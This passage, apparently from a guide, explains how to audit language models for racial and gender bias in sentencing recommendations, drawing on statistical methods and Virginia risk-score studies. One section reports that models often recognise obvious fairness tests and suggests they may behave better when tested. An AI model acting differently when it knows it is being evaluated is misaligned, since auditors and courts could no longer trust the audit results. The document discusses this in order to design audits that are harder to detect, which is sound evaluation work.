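Dependence between tests doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, which is still about 10, but it makes unusually high counts more likely. As an extreme example, suppose the 96 tests formed 24 groups of four, and the tests in each group always gave the same result. The probability of at least 19 false alarms would rise from 0.3% to about 8.5%. A count of 39, the highest in the study, would still be very unlikely. The finding of systematic bias is therefore secure for the models with the highest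 counts, but less secure for models with counts near 19.

An auditor can avoid assuming that the tests are independent by randomly shuffling the labels among the versions of each case and rerunning all 96 tests. Doing this thousands of times shows how many false alarms to expect from these cases.

The binomial test also can't show which of the significant results are real. To address this, Vohra and Ravikiran, like Young and Matthews, used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they report. An auditor should also choose the main comparisons before seeing the data, since a gap found after trying dozens of comparisons is much weaker evidence.

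### When no gap appears

A result that is not significant may mean only that the audit was too small to detect a gap in sanctions. The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit is 2 months and the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.3 to 1.3 months, the auditor can conclude that the gap is below the limit. An interval from −3 to 4 months is also not significant, but it does not rule out a serious disparity.

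An auditor can also plant a known disparity in the data and see whether the analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 in their triage rankings, they recovered 0.48. When they planted a gap of 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A sentencing auditor could add two months to every woman's sentence in a copy of the results. If the analysis missed the change, its failure to find a gap in the real results would be weak evidence that none exists.

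### From the test to real use

How the auditor asks for an answer could affect the result. Earlier research on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. They still conclude that an audit's results apply only to the format and wording it used, since a model that passes when giving ratings could behave differently when ranking. A court that plans to ask a model for sentences in months should therefore test it with the same request.

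Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question about the purpose of requests. The models identified obvious name swaps as fairness tests 89% of the time, compared with 2% for disguised requests, in which the applications also differed in quality.

Asking a model to pick a request's purpose from a list may overstate how often it recognizes a fairness test. When the researchers did this, models chose the fairness test for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests with no demographic contrast, probably because the list suggested the answer. A sentencing auditor can make the test less obvious by sending each version of a case separately, mixed with unrelated cases, and should use an open question to check whether the model recognized the test.

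Fictional cases let the auditor control every fact, but they are much tidier than real files. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) makes this criticism of laboratory studies of human judgement, whose participants see only consistent and relevant facts. Real judges also see police reports, victim statements and unstructured clinical assessments. Real judgments are a more realistic test, but a model's training data may include the outcomes, so the auditor should use cases decided after that data ends. A court could then run the model on current cases without showing judges its recommendations.

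### Audit the judge and the model together

Even a model that passes all these tests may lead to unequal sentences once judges use it. Suppose judges would normally give 30 months and a model recommends 20 for every defendant. If judges accept the recommendation for 80% of White defendants and 60% of Black defendants, the average sentence will be 22 months for White defendants and 24 for Black defendants, even though the model treats both groups identically.

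Something similar happened in Virginia with a risk score, which is not a language model. The state added the score to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges still made the final decision and often used their discretion. According to *Judging Risk*, 42% of the offenders whom the score classed as low-risk received an alternative sentence, and judges varied widely in how they used the score.

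According to Tulane University's account of research by Yi-Jen Ho, the recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. But judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often when the defendant was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than otherwise similar offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

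Tulane's account also reports that the reoffending rate was about 14% when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative sentence and nearly 26% when they chose incarceration instead. This doesn't prove that following the score reduces reoffending, because judges may have imprisoned the people they had good reason to think were more dangerous.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported less favourable results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. They compared offenders just either side of a risk score's low-risk cutoff, who were otherwise similar. Those who just qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences were about 23% shorter, which shows that the score influenced judges.

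Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences before and after Virginia adopted the score, using offenders ineligible for it as a control group. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for high-risk offenders offset shorter ones for low-risk offenders. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the later published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

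Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, but could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts where the score had the most influence, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to White defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards White defendants than Black defendants with the same high scores. Stevenson and Doleac, unlike Ho, found no significant racial difference in how judges treated low-risk defendants. An auditor should therefore break down how often judges depart from a recommendation by the defendant's race and by the severity of the recommendation.

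Departures from the score were not always harmful. Young people received high risk scores, but judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to keep defendants under 23 out of jail or prison than older defendants with similar scores. If judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of by 4. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges considered young people less blameworthy. On von Hirsch's account, these departures made the sentences more proportionate.

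The best way to measure the combined effect is to show the recommendation to judges in a random half of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first field trial of this kind, which tested a pretrial risk score in 1,891 cases. Judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrong predictions about reoffending did not change significantly. A language model can supply persuasive reasons for its recommendation, so judges might follow it more often than they follow a score alone.

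### After deployment

Appeals provide evidence once a model is in use, but only about the people who appeal. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 users, 500 appeal, and reviewers reverse 200 of the suspensions. That is 40% of the appealed suspensions but only 2% of all suspensions, and neither figure is the true error rate.

The platform could estimate that rate by having reviewers check a random sample of the suspensions that nobody appealed. If 5% of the sample were wrong, about 475 of the 9,500 unappealed suspensions would be mistakes, more than twice as many as the appeals had corrected. The reviewers should choose their own penalty before seeing the model's, so that it doesn't influence their choice. The sample should also include posts that received no penalty, because users rarely appeal against leniency.

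Legal challenges are an even weaker signal. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics on racial disparities to challenge their sentences. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) reports that a state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had decided such a claim on its merits, and the courts rejected the claim in two of them. Few defendants can afford the data and statistical expertise these claims require, so a lack of successful challenges is not evidence that sentences are fair.

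Komarla's platform uses 95,000 prison records, which leave out anyone not sentenced to prison. An auditor who relied on records like these could compare the lengths of prison terms but would miss a disparity in who avoided prison, such as the one Ho found in Virginia. A court should therefore keep every recommendation alongside the judge's final sentence, including sentences without prison.

The court should also regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases, because a provider may change a model without telling its customers. The set should stay private so that developers can't train on it. If the model's answers shift by more than the usual variation between runs, the court should stop using its recommendations until someone has repeated the full audit.
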